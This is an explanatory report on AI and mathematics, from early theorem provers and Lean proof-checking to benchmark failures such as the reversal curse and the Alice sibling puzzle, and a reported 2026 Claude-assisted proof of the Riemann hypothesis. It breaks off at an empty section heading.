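# AI in mathematics: from basic logic errors to major open results, and whether progress will plateau

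## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence in mathematics covers programs that solve mathematical problems, search for proofs, and check proofs written by people or other programs. The field is nearly as old as the computer, but since 2022 most of the attention has gone to language models, the kind of system behind chat assistants. At first these models made mistakes in short sums and simple inferences. Some forecasters expected them to settle famous conjectures within years, while others expected them to stall well short of that. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain the proof-checking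 language Lean and its library certified the proof the next day.

### Two claims

The old disagreement contains two claims that evidence can count against. One is that AI could pass quickly from elementary logic errors to major open results. An elementary logic error is a mistake in a short inference or calculation that a careful schoolchild would not make, such as answering that Carl is the tallest after being told that Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl. An open problem is a precise mathematical question with no published answer. A major open result is the solution of an open problem that specialists had long tried to solve and regarded as central. Famous conjectures often stand for a century, so going from elementary errors to settling one within ten years counts as quick.

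The other claim is that AI would plateau before it reached major open results. A plateau means that the difficulty of the problems AI can solve stops rising, or rises much more slowly, for a lasting period despite more computing power and new models.

These claims are not exact opposites, because slow, steady progress over forty years would refute both. AI could also reach a major result quickly and then stall, which would refute the claim about an early plateau but leave the sceptics right that a ceiling exists.

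Both claims are also vague about how much human help is allowed. A proof that a model finds alone is stronger evidence than one it finds with an expert's guidance, but the two can be hard to tell apart. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt tried to show which work was human and which was AI in a paper on an open problem that, by his account, OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved without human input. He labelled every paragraph as written by a person or an AI and linked to the prompts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. Somebody still had to write the prompts and decide which output to keep.

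### A scale of difficulty

The easiest problems in this report are school word problems. For example, a farmer packs 132 eggs into boxes of twelve and sells each box for $3. How much money does she receive? The solver has to choose two operations and do them in the right order to get $33.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the strongest school students, requires proofs. Its first problem, in 1959, was to show that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) does not simplify for any natural number n. Three times the denominator minus twice the numerator is 1, so any number that divides both must divide 1. The proof uses only school algebra, and the hard part is finding that combination. In modern Olympiad problems the key step is much harder to find, and contestants get four and a half hours to solve three of them.

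The publishable lemma comes next. It is a smaller new statement that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. A good example comes from Pafnuty Chebyshev's 1852 work on prime numbers. It uses a function ψ(x), which is the sum of log p over every power of a prime p up to x (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on). Chebyshev showed that ψ(x) + ψ(x/2) + ψ(x/3) + … equals the logarithm of x!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to x. When x = 4, the only nonzero terms are ψ(4) = log 12 and ψ(2) = log 2, which add up to log 24, and 4! is 24. This result was new in 1852, though a student can now prove it in an afternoon.

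A minor open problem is a question that specialists have posed and left unanswered, usually because few of them have put much time into it. One example concerns the sum of the terms ±1/n over the whole numbers n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where the sign is plus if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and minus if it has an odd number. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the running total drops below zero infinitely often, but only in 2008 did Peter Borwein, Ron Ferguson and Michael Mossinghoff find the first place where it does, at n = 72,185,376,951,205.

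Famous conjectures are at the top. The best-known list of them contains seven problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, announced in Paris on 24 May 2000. The institute offered $1 million for each and, as its *Millennium Prize Problems* records, set no time limit. Only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, counted as solved when Alpöge posted his proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

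The biggest step on this scale is probably from the Olympiad to the lemma. A contestant knows the setter has a short solution, but a researcher may not know whether the statement is even true. The scale ranks problems by how hard people find them. The order may be different for machines (the 2008 search was largely computation), so a program can solve a problem high on the scale and still fail at one lower down.

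### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about a function, but much of the interest in it comes from prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number t, roughly one number in log t is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions from 2 to x gives the logarithmic integral Li(x), an estimate of π(x), the number of primes up to x. For the first trillion numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes. It is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Nobody could prove how large the error might become for larger x.

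The function is the zeta function, and Quanta Magazine introduces it through a familiar sum. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Square the denominators and it settles down, to about 1.645. The zeta function puts a variable in the exponent:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century that this sum over all whole numbers equals a product over the primes, with one factor 1/(1 − 1/p^s) for each prime p. Each factor expands into 1 + 1/p^s + 1/p^(2s) + …, and multiplying the expansions produces the sum's term for each whole number exactly once, because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way. So the function contains complete information about the primes.

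In 1859, Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and can be pictured as a point on a plane. The series converges only when the real part is above 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to the rest of the plane, except at s = 1. The alternating series 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − … converges for every s with positive real part, and dividing it by 1 − 2^(1−s) gives ζ(s) there. A symmetry between the values at s and 1 − s gives the values on the remaining half of the plane.

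A zero is a point where the function equals 0. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial because they are easy to find and explain. All the others lie in the critical strip, where the real part is between 0 and 1. They are symmetric about the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. The first three zeros going up this line have imaginary parts of about 14.135, 21.022 and 25.011. Enrico Bombieri, an Italian number theorist, states the hypothesis as "The nontrivial zeros of ζ(s) have real part equal to 1/2."

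Why should that matter for counting primes? Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives the informal answer, that each zero contributes finer detail to the sequence of primes. The exact answer is a formula that Hans von Mangoldt proved, and that the French mathematician Alain Connes (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis*, sets out in his survey of the subject. It uses the same ψ(x) as Chebyshev's lemma:

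ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ/ρ − log(2π) − ½ log(1 − 1/x²)

The sum Σ runs over all the non-trivial zeros ρ. The leading x is the smooth trend and the last two terms hardly matter, so all the irregularity of the primes is in the sum. Each zero adds a wave. The zero's imaginary part sets how fast the wave oscillates, and its real part, β, sets how tall the wave grows, because the size of x^ρ is x^β. At x = one trillion, x^β is one million if β = 1/2 and one billion if β = 3/4. Since the zeros are symmetric about the critical line, a zero to the left of it would have a partner to the right with a taller wave. The hypothesis is therefore equivalent to no wave growing faster than the square root of x.

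If that is true, the error in the prime count is at most about √x · log x. Lowell Schoenfeld worked out a precise version in 1976. When x is one trillion, his bound is roughly 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,262.

Computers had given plenty of support before there was a proof. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found all of them on the line. But calculations about primes have misled people. Li(x) is larger than the true count π(x) in every case anyone has computed, yet J. E. Littlewood showed in 1914 that which of the two is larger changes infinitely often. Connes cites work that puts the first change below about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, a number no computer will count up to.

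### Zero-free regions

Short of a full proof, mathematicians can try to show that part of the critical strip contains no zeros. Such a part is a zero-free region. The earliest results cleared only the right-hand edge, the line with real part 1, and that was already enough to prove the prime number theorem, the statement that the estimate becomes accurate in percentage terms as x grows. Charles de la Vallée Poussin then pushed slightly into the strip. His region consists of the points s with

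real part of s ≥ 1 − c/log(|t| + 2)

where t is the imaginary part of s and c is a small positive constant. The region tapers. At a height of one trillion it is half as wide as at a height of one million, and it keeps narrowing towards nothing. Later mathematicians widened it a little, but for more than a century every region that anyone proved tapered too.

A zero-free region of fixed width would be a much stronger result. If no zero has a real part above some fixed number θ smaller than 1, then no wave in the formula grows faster than x^θ, and the error in the prime count is at most about x^θ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that such a θ exists. The Riemann hypothesis is the case θ = 1/2, the smallest value possible.

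Another line of partial progress counts the zeros on the critical line. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that there are infinitely many. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third of all the non-trivial zeros are on the line, and according to Connes, the record was 41.7% at the start of 2026. Even a proof for 99% would leave open where the rest are, and a single non-trivial zero off the line would make the hypothesis false.

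### Language models and reasoning models

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, until it picks a marker that ends the answer. The probabilities come from a large network of numerical weights, which developers set by making the network predict the next token across an enormous body of writing and adjusting the weights after each prediction. Nothing in this procedure tests whether a sentence is true, and a false proof in good textbook style can look probable at every token. The amount of computation per token is also essentially fixed. A model that has to answer 17 × 24 straight away gets one pass through the network to find the first digit, the same as for 2 × 2.

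A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. For 17 × 24 it might write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 408. Each line becomes input for the next, so the model can store intermediate results, use more computation on harder problems, and drop an approach that leads to a contradiction. Developers produce this behaviour largely by training the model on problems where a program can check the answer or proof and reward the model if it is correct. The working can still contain a mistake, and in a long argument a human referee may need months to find it.

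### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. It treats a mathematical statement as a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object that fits the description. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one writes a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. Long proofs are built from the same material. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks that every piece of the finished object fits where it is used. A formal proof is one that such a checker has accepted. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof, and whatever method they used, including guesswork.

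People still have to check three things that the kernel does not settle, according to noze's blog article *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The proof may use an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, beyond the three standard ones. It may also contain a shortcut such as the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a missing step and everything built on it. Lean has commands that expose both. The third check, whether the formal statement at the top of the file means the same as the conjecture in its title, is harder to automate. If somebody has defined the zeta function wrongly, Lean will certify a theorem about the wrong function. Bugs in Lean are also a risk. In 2026 it accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known puzzle about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. The proof exploited a fault in the software, which the developers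 then fixed.

For most of Lean's history, the main obstacle to formalizing proofs was the labour involved. Volunteers have built a shared library, Mathlib, which held more than 210,000 theorems by May 2025, but a research proof usually needs a great deal that is not in it. Large projects therefore start from a blueprint, which sets out every statement the proof needs and how those statements depend on each other. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one for the prime number theorem, where software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend would each take on a single goal. Autoformalization uses AI to do this work by translating ordinary mathematical text into a formal language.

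### What would count as a plateau

A plateau would mean that the problems AI can solve stop getting harder, and that this lasts while developers keep adding computing power and releasing new models. If, for two or three years, each new model solved more minor open problems than the one before but none solved anything harder, that would be a plateau even though the total number of solved problems kept rising.

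Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are a poor guide to whether progress will plateau. Their usual measure is the solve rate, which is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, at a stated budget such as one try per question. Once a model solves nearly every question, its solve rate levels off because few unsolved questions remain, and some of those may have wrong answer keys. Only harder questions can then show whether models have stopped improving. Solve rates are also not comparable across very different budgets, such as one try per question and a thousand.

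A failed attempt is little evidence of a plateau by itself. On 10 August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had improved a related result. The company did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American judged that week that the problem was no closer to a solution. Alpöge posted his proof in November. If progress stopped because developers ran out of money or kept their strongest models switched off, that would not be a plateau either, because the definition requires that computing power and new models keep coming.

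Hindsight can also make a problem seem easier than it was. Anyone who decides, each time a machine solves a problem, that it was never very hard can always report a plateau. Using rankings that people made before machines could solve the problems avoids this. One example is the Clay Institute's list, which has not changed since 2000.

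## 1956 to 2020: machine proofs before language models, and why they stalled

Before language models existed, machine mathematics had started fast and then stalled for a long time. It began with the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. Newell and Simon first described it in a RAND Corporation report of 15 June 1956, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. The program was designed to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

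The program worked backwards. Given a statement, it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would prove it or reduce it to an easier statement, which it then tried to prove. It used rules of thumb, which Newell and Simon called heuristics, to limit what it tried. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems it attempted. The proof of theorem 2.45, which states that if "P or Q" is false then P is false, took 12 minutes. For theorem 2.85, the program found a more elegant proof than the one in the book. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* refused an article about this proof because it listed a program as an author, according to Simon Colton's survey of the field up to 2002, *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*.

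### The ten-year forecast

On 14 November 1957, at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

The next few years seemed to support him. In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the same branch of logic as the Logic Theorist. He reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* that it proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in about 37 minutes, all but three of which were spent reading input and printing. Theorem 2.45 took about three seconds. Wang used a different computer, so the times are not strictly comparable, but he also had a better method. His program broke each statement into simpler parts until only single letters were left. For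 example, to prove that "not (P or Q)" implies "not P", it is enough to prove that P implies "P or Q", which holds because P is on both sides. This method always ends with a proof or a counterexample, without using rules of thumb.

Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but this did not happen. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the geometry program as his example of how AI researchers fooled themselves. A leading cyberneticist had praised the program for finding a proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, which he said the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. The proof, which compares the triangle with its own mirror image, goes back to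 Pappus in about 300 AD.

Dreyfus thought the whole field was stagnating, and he was right about theorem proving. He also thought that the harder kinds of intelligent activity would need entirely different computers, with the human brain as the only prototype. That now looks wrong, since language models run on digital computers. As for the forecast, Colton still found it hard to claim in 2002 that a computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians would consider important.

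### Resolution, and how the search explodes

Wang's fastest program handled only "and", "or", "not" and "if". Most mathematics also needs variables, to make statements about all numbers or all triangles. Programs of the early 1960s dealt with a variable by trying every term that the vocabulary could express. Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) identified the growth in the number of terms as the main obstacle. If the vocabulary has only one constant and one operation that combines two terms, repeatedly combining terms increases their number from 1 to 2, 5, 26 and then 677. A rule with three variables then has 677³ instances, more than 310 million.

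John Alan Robinson's method, resolution, leaves a variable open until something determines it. It proves a statement by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. Suppose a program knows that 3 divides 12 and that 12 divides 60, and has to prove that 3 divides 60. It also has the general rule that if x divides y and y divides z, then x divides z. Resolution first rewrites the rule as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold:

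x does not divide y, or y does not divide z, or x divides z.

Each step takes two lists, one containing a claim and the other its denial, and substitutes values that make the two match. It then deletes the claim and its denial and joins the remaining items into one list.

1. The assumption "3 does not divide 60" contradicts "x divides z" when x is 3 and z is 60. What remains is "3 does not divide y, or y does not divide 60".
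2. The fact "3 divides 12" removes the first alternative when y is 12. What remains is "12 does not divide 60".
3. The fact "12 divides 60" removes that too. An empty list has no alternative that could hold, so the assumption was false and 3 divides 60.

Trying every value would have meant 27 versions of the rule for just these three numbers. Robinson proved that resolution is complete, meaning that if the starting lists contradict each other, enough steps will always produce the empty list.

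The difficulty is the number of combinations a program may have to try, because the method does not specify which lists to combine. The divisibility rule can combine with itself to give a rule about four numbers, then five, and so on forever. Suppose a program starts with ten lists and every pair yields one new list. After one round it has 55 lists, after two 1,540, after three about 1.2 million, and after four about 704 billion. Even a computer a thousand times faster would not finish the fifth round. Real searches grow less regularly, because many pairs do not match and good programs discard duplicates, but they grow in a similar way.

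### The four-colour theorem and the Robbins conjecture

Computers did settle two well-known questions during these decades. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw in it 11 years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem. They supposed that some map needs a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of around 1,500 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer then checked that a four-colouring of some smaller map would always lead to a four-colouring of the original, so the supposed map cannot exist. The checking took about 1,200 hours of computing time, by Colton's account, and nobody could repeat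 it by hand.

Appel and Haken had the idea for the proof, and the program only worked through the cases. Later computer proofs divided the work the same way. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, appeared in 2005 with several gigabytes of calculations, and a 2016 proof about Pythagorean triples ran to 200 terabytes. Each time, somebody first had to reduce a claim about infinitely many things to a finite list. Nobody had such a reduction for the Riemann hypothesis, so checking 12 trillion zeros had not proved it.

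The Robbins conjecture is closer to what Simon had in mind, because here the program did find the proof. It concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write + for "or" and n for "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether all of Boolean algebra follows from three laws. Two of them are that the order and the grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

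In terms of true and false, this means that "(x or y) and (x or not y)" is equivalent to x, which is easy to check. It is harder to prove the reverse, that these laws imply all the others, such as n(n(x)) = x. Robbins could not prove it, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students studied the problem but did not solve it.

In the early 1980s Steve Winker proved by hand that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave his program EQP the Robbins equation and the assumption that no such pair exists. In October 1996, after searching for about eight days, EQP derived a contradiction in a 15-step proof. Veroff (2002) notes in *Robbins Algebra* that the proof relied on conditions people had already shown to be sufficient.

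McCune also had to limit the search. Because order and grouping make no difference, two sums of n terms can match in as many as n! ways, as Hurd (2004) explains in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*. For ten terms that is up to 3,628,800 matches in a single step, and EQP used a heuristic to discard most of them. Even in this best case for automatic proof, a person guided the search. McCune, quoted in Mathesis Universalis (1997), describes the user making many runs, studying the output and adjusting the settings before trying again.

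No run of famous results followed, because the Robbins conjecture had suited the machines unusually well. It needs one short equation and almost no background. A proof about the zeta function needs complex numbers, limits and thousands of earlier theorems, and the search has to try combining each of these with all the rest.

Provers had many smaller successes. The program SATO settled more than 100 open questions about quasigroups, which are multiplication tables where each symbol appears once in every row and column. But few mathematicians took an interest. Colton describes one mathematician who published many results from Otter, another of McCune's provers, without ever running it. He sent McCune the statements, and McCune tuned the settings and emailed back the proofs. Developers found more use for provers in checking hardware and software. Simon told Colton that the field had gone wrong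 by replacing heuristics with complete methods.

More users would have helped but would not have stopped the explosion. The number of solved problems kept rising and computers got vastly faster, but the problems that provers could solve without a human first reducing them got little harder. This meets the previous section's definition of a plateau, though a small, poorly funded field is an imperfect test.

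### What logic rules out

Some people have drawn the stronger conclusion that mathematics itself limits what machines can do, usually starting from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms includes basic arithmetic and a program could list them, some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. So no program with one fixed set of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic.

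This does not mean that any particular conjecture is unprovable. Wang observed that nobody had found an ordinary theorem of number theory that the usual axioms could not prove. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a fairly natural statement that the standard axioms for whole numbers cannot prove, but the stronger axioms of set theory can. And if the Lean certificate of November 2026 holds up, the Riemann hypothesis is provable.

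The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem does not limit people, because they can see that the unprovable statement is true. But they can see this only if they know that the axioms are consistent, and a program given that consistency as an extra axiom can prove the statement too.

Another limit is undecidability. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly decide, for every statement of logic, whether it has a proof. Turing had already shown that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. The claim that a program stops can be translated into a logical statement that is provable exactly when the program stops, so a program that could always decide provability could also always decide stopping. A resolution search for a proof that does not exist may therefore run forever, and its user may never learn whether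 to keep waiting.

Despite undecidability, a program can in principle find a proof of any provable statement by checking every possible text in order of length. Many questions also belong to parts of logic where a program can always decide whether a statement is provable. Wang was surprised to find that all the theorems in *Principia*'s chapters on "all" and "some" belong to one such part.

Checking every text is hopeless unless the proof is short, and Gödel found that some short statements have only enormous proofs. An example is "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols," where Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the statement were false, it would have a proof that short, and Peano arithmetic would prove a falsehood. So the statement is true if the axioms are sound. It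 can then be proved in Peano arithmetic by checking all the shorter texts, but any proof needs at least a googolplex symbols, too many to fit in the universe.

A stronger set of axioms can shorten the proof to a few lines, and both mathematicians and machines are free to adopt one. There is also no sign that famous conjectures are usually of this type, although real proofs can get very long. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up between 10,000 and 20,000 journal pages.

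All of these limits also apply to people, who start from axioms, have no universal test for provability, and cannot write down a googolplex of symbols. Some questions will therefore stay out of reach for everybody, but these limits give no reason to expect machines to stall below the level of a good mathematician. The provers of 1996 lacked a mathematician's sense of which step was worth trying.

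### Neural networks choose the steps

That sense can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a proof has 15 steps and a program has 20 options at each. There are about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take roughly a million years. Narrowing the options to the best five at each step would cut the search to eight and a half hours.

From the mid-2010s, researchers trained neural networks on existing formal proofs to do this narrowing. In 2016 Daniel Whalen's Holophrasm proved about 14% of its test theorems, which came from Metamath, a formal language with a large library of proofs. In 2020 *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, by Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, introduced GPT-f, a language model that went further. They trained it first on general text and mathematics from the web, then on proof steps from the Metamath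 library.

A Metamath step names an earlier theorem and gives the expressions to substitute for its variables. GPT-f took the current goal as text input and generated such steps, typically 32 attempts per goal, and a checker rejected the invalid ones. Each valid step left new, smaller goals. At first, the search continued from the goal whose preceding steps the model had rated most probable. Later, Polu and Sutskever also trained the model on its own searches to estimate whether a goal was provable.

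GPT-f proved 56.2% of the theorems held back for testing, against 21.2% for the best earlier system. Some of its proofs were shorter than those in the Metamath library, and the volunteers who run the library adopted them.

GPT-f could write expressions that did not appear anywhere in the problem, which was more important than its score. In the divisibility example, resolution could fill in y because 12 was already in the premises. Often the missing expression is the whole idea of the proof. To show that there is a prime larger than n, for example, one can use n! + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any number from 2 to n, so all its prime factors are larger than n. A program that blindly lists the infinitely many possible expressions may take a very long time to reach a useful one, whereas a language model can guess.

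The theorems used to test GPT-f all had human proofs already, and many were small steps in a library, so it was still a long way from solving open problems. The checker rejected its wrong guesses, which used a little computing time but never got into the proof. A language model that answered questions in plain English had no checker to catch its errors.

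## 2021 to 2024: language models fail at school problems and simple logic

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), from the University of California, Berkeley, introduced a test of how well language models solve mathematical problems written in ordinary English. It has 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. Each problem has a single final answer, and a program checks the model's answer against it. For example, one problem asks how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose if he has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. There are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows, so the answer is seven.

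The problems are hard for people too. Six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of them without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, making only arithmetic slips.

Language models did far worse. The best score, 6.9%, came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical weights in its network) that had first been trained on millions of exercises. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger but without that extra training, got 5.2%. When the GPT-2 model wrote out its working before answering, its score fell to 5.3%. A smaller GPT-2 got only about 40% right even when given the whole solution except the final answer.

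### The case against scaling

At the time, researchers were solving most language model tests just by making the models larger, but Hendrycks and colleagues argued that MATH was an exception. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 5.4%, and one with 15 times as many parameters scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. They called this impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

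Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, then paid forecasters on Hypermind, a website where people earn money for accurate probabilities, to predict the best MATH score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In August and September 2021, they gave point estimates of 12.7% for 2022 and just over 50% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how high these forecasts were. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was far too hard for models.

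On 30 June 2022, Google researchers reported that their model Minerva had scored 50.3%. Forecasters had expected roughly that score at the fourth deadline, but Minerva reached it by the first.

In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) considers whether the forecasters were just careless. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions, which may have made the forecasts look worse. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a respected group, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group saw only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the 50.3% reached in 2022.

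The Minerva paper appeared on the day of the deadline and lists 6.9% as the previous best published score. By that figure, the 12.7% forecast would have looked too optimistic a day earlier. The forecasters had expected steady improvement, but the score rose suddenly with Minerva.

### How Minerva reached 50%

Minerva began as PaLM, a general-purpose Google model with 540 billion parameters that scored 8.8% on MATH. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes training it further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, keeping the formulas that ordinary web processing often strips out. This training raised the score to 33.6% with one attempt per problem.

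Minerva also used chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues described in 2022. The user puts a few solved problems before the new one, with every step written out, and the model continues in the same style. Minerva's prompt for MATH contained four solved problems. Writing out the steps helps for the same reason that a reasoning model's long working does.

But a year earlier, writing out its steps had lowered GPT-2's score. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that an early mistake made the rest of the solution go wrong, and they expected writing out steps to help once models became more reliable. For example, if a model gets each step right 80% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it gets a ten-step solution right 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

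The rest of the gain came from majority voting. The model solves the same problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program picks the most common final answer. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised Minerva's score from 33.6% to 50.3%. Voting works because a problem usually has only one right answer, while mistakes can lead to many different wrong ones. If a model finds the right answer in 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong ones, the right answer gets about 26 of 64 votes and each wrong one about six. But if most attempts make the same mistake, the program picks that wrong answer.

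These scores were based only on the final answer, so a correct number after faulty working earned full marks. That is a serious weakness for anyone interested in proofs, where the working matters.

Minerva passed 40% with far fewer than 10³⁵ parameters, but this does not refute the narrower claim that scaling alone would not be enough. PaLM's score rose only from 1.5% to 8.8% as it grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. Progress did need new methods, as Hendrycks and colleagues had said, but nearly everyone failed to foresee how soon they would come and how simple they would be.

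### The reversal curse

Competition problems require knowledge, calculation and ingenuity, so a wrong answer does not show what went wrong. Other researchers looked for failures on questions so simple that a wrong answer could have only one cause. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A".

Researchers invented people and facts about them, so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data, and trained GPT-3 on 30 rephrasings of each fact. One group of sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". For these facts, GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7% of the time when a new question gave the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts stated with the name first, GPT-3 gave the right name no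 higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description.

Real facts showed a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the child when given the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal personal information, which would make the 33% figure too low. But Meta's Llama models, tested before any such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

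This is a failure of memory, although it looks like one of elementary logic because "A is B" implies "B is A" when both refer to the same person. Models can easily reverse the fact when it is in the prompt. But training a model to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" after a description does little to help it predict the description after the name. People have a milder version of this problem. Most can say the alphabet quickly, for example, but struggle to say it backwards. The problem could still matter in mathematics, where people often know the conclusion they want and have to remember a theorem that gives it.

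The curse also depends on training. It was a product of one common training method, and other methods could largely remove it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learns by filling gaps in a text and so sees the words on both sides. On one of the reversal tasks, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. A different kind of further training raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names in their normal order, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

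### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

A family puzzle comes closer to isolating a single step of reasoning, because the question contains everything the solver needs. Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too.

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested dozens of models on four versions of this puzzle that differed only in their numbers. Every model answered every version at least 30 times with each of three sets of instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with 65% correct on average, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with 43%. Most models stayed below 20%, and some never gave a right answer. The usual mistake was to give the number of Alice's sisters without counting Alice herself.

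These averages slightly understate the models' ability, because one set of instructions told them to give only the answer. The other two allowed working, but the results still depended heavily on the numbers in the problem. Although the reasoning is identical, GPT-4 got almost every attempt wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost every attempt right when she had one sister and four brothers.

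The experiment is convincing mainly because of its control questions. Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family and asked how many girls there are in total. This question has the same answer as the original and also requires recognizing that Alice is a girl and adding one. Most models got it right nearly every time, including some that had scored zero on the original. They also did well when asked how many siblings Alice has, or how many brothers her sister has. So the models could add and work out other relationships in the family, but they could not reliably answer from the brother's position.

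The models were probably not imagining half-sisters, whom Alice and her brother might not share, because their results varied in the same way on a version about friends. That version states that all the people mentioned are friends with each other and have no other friends.

Majority voting would not have helped. When Alice had four sisters, most of GPT-4o's answers were "four", which was wrong, so a vote would have selected that answer over the occasional correct one. The models also gave confident justifications for wrong answers. Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, described one of its wrong conclusions as "straightforward and clear".

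### New numbers and irrelevant details

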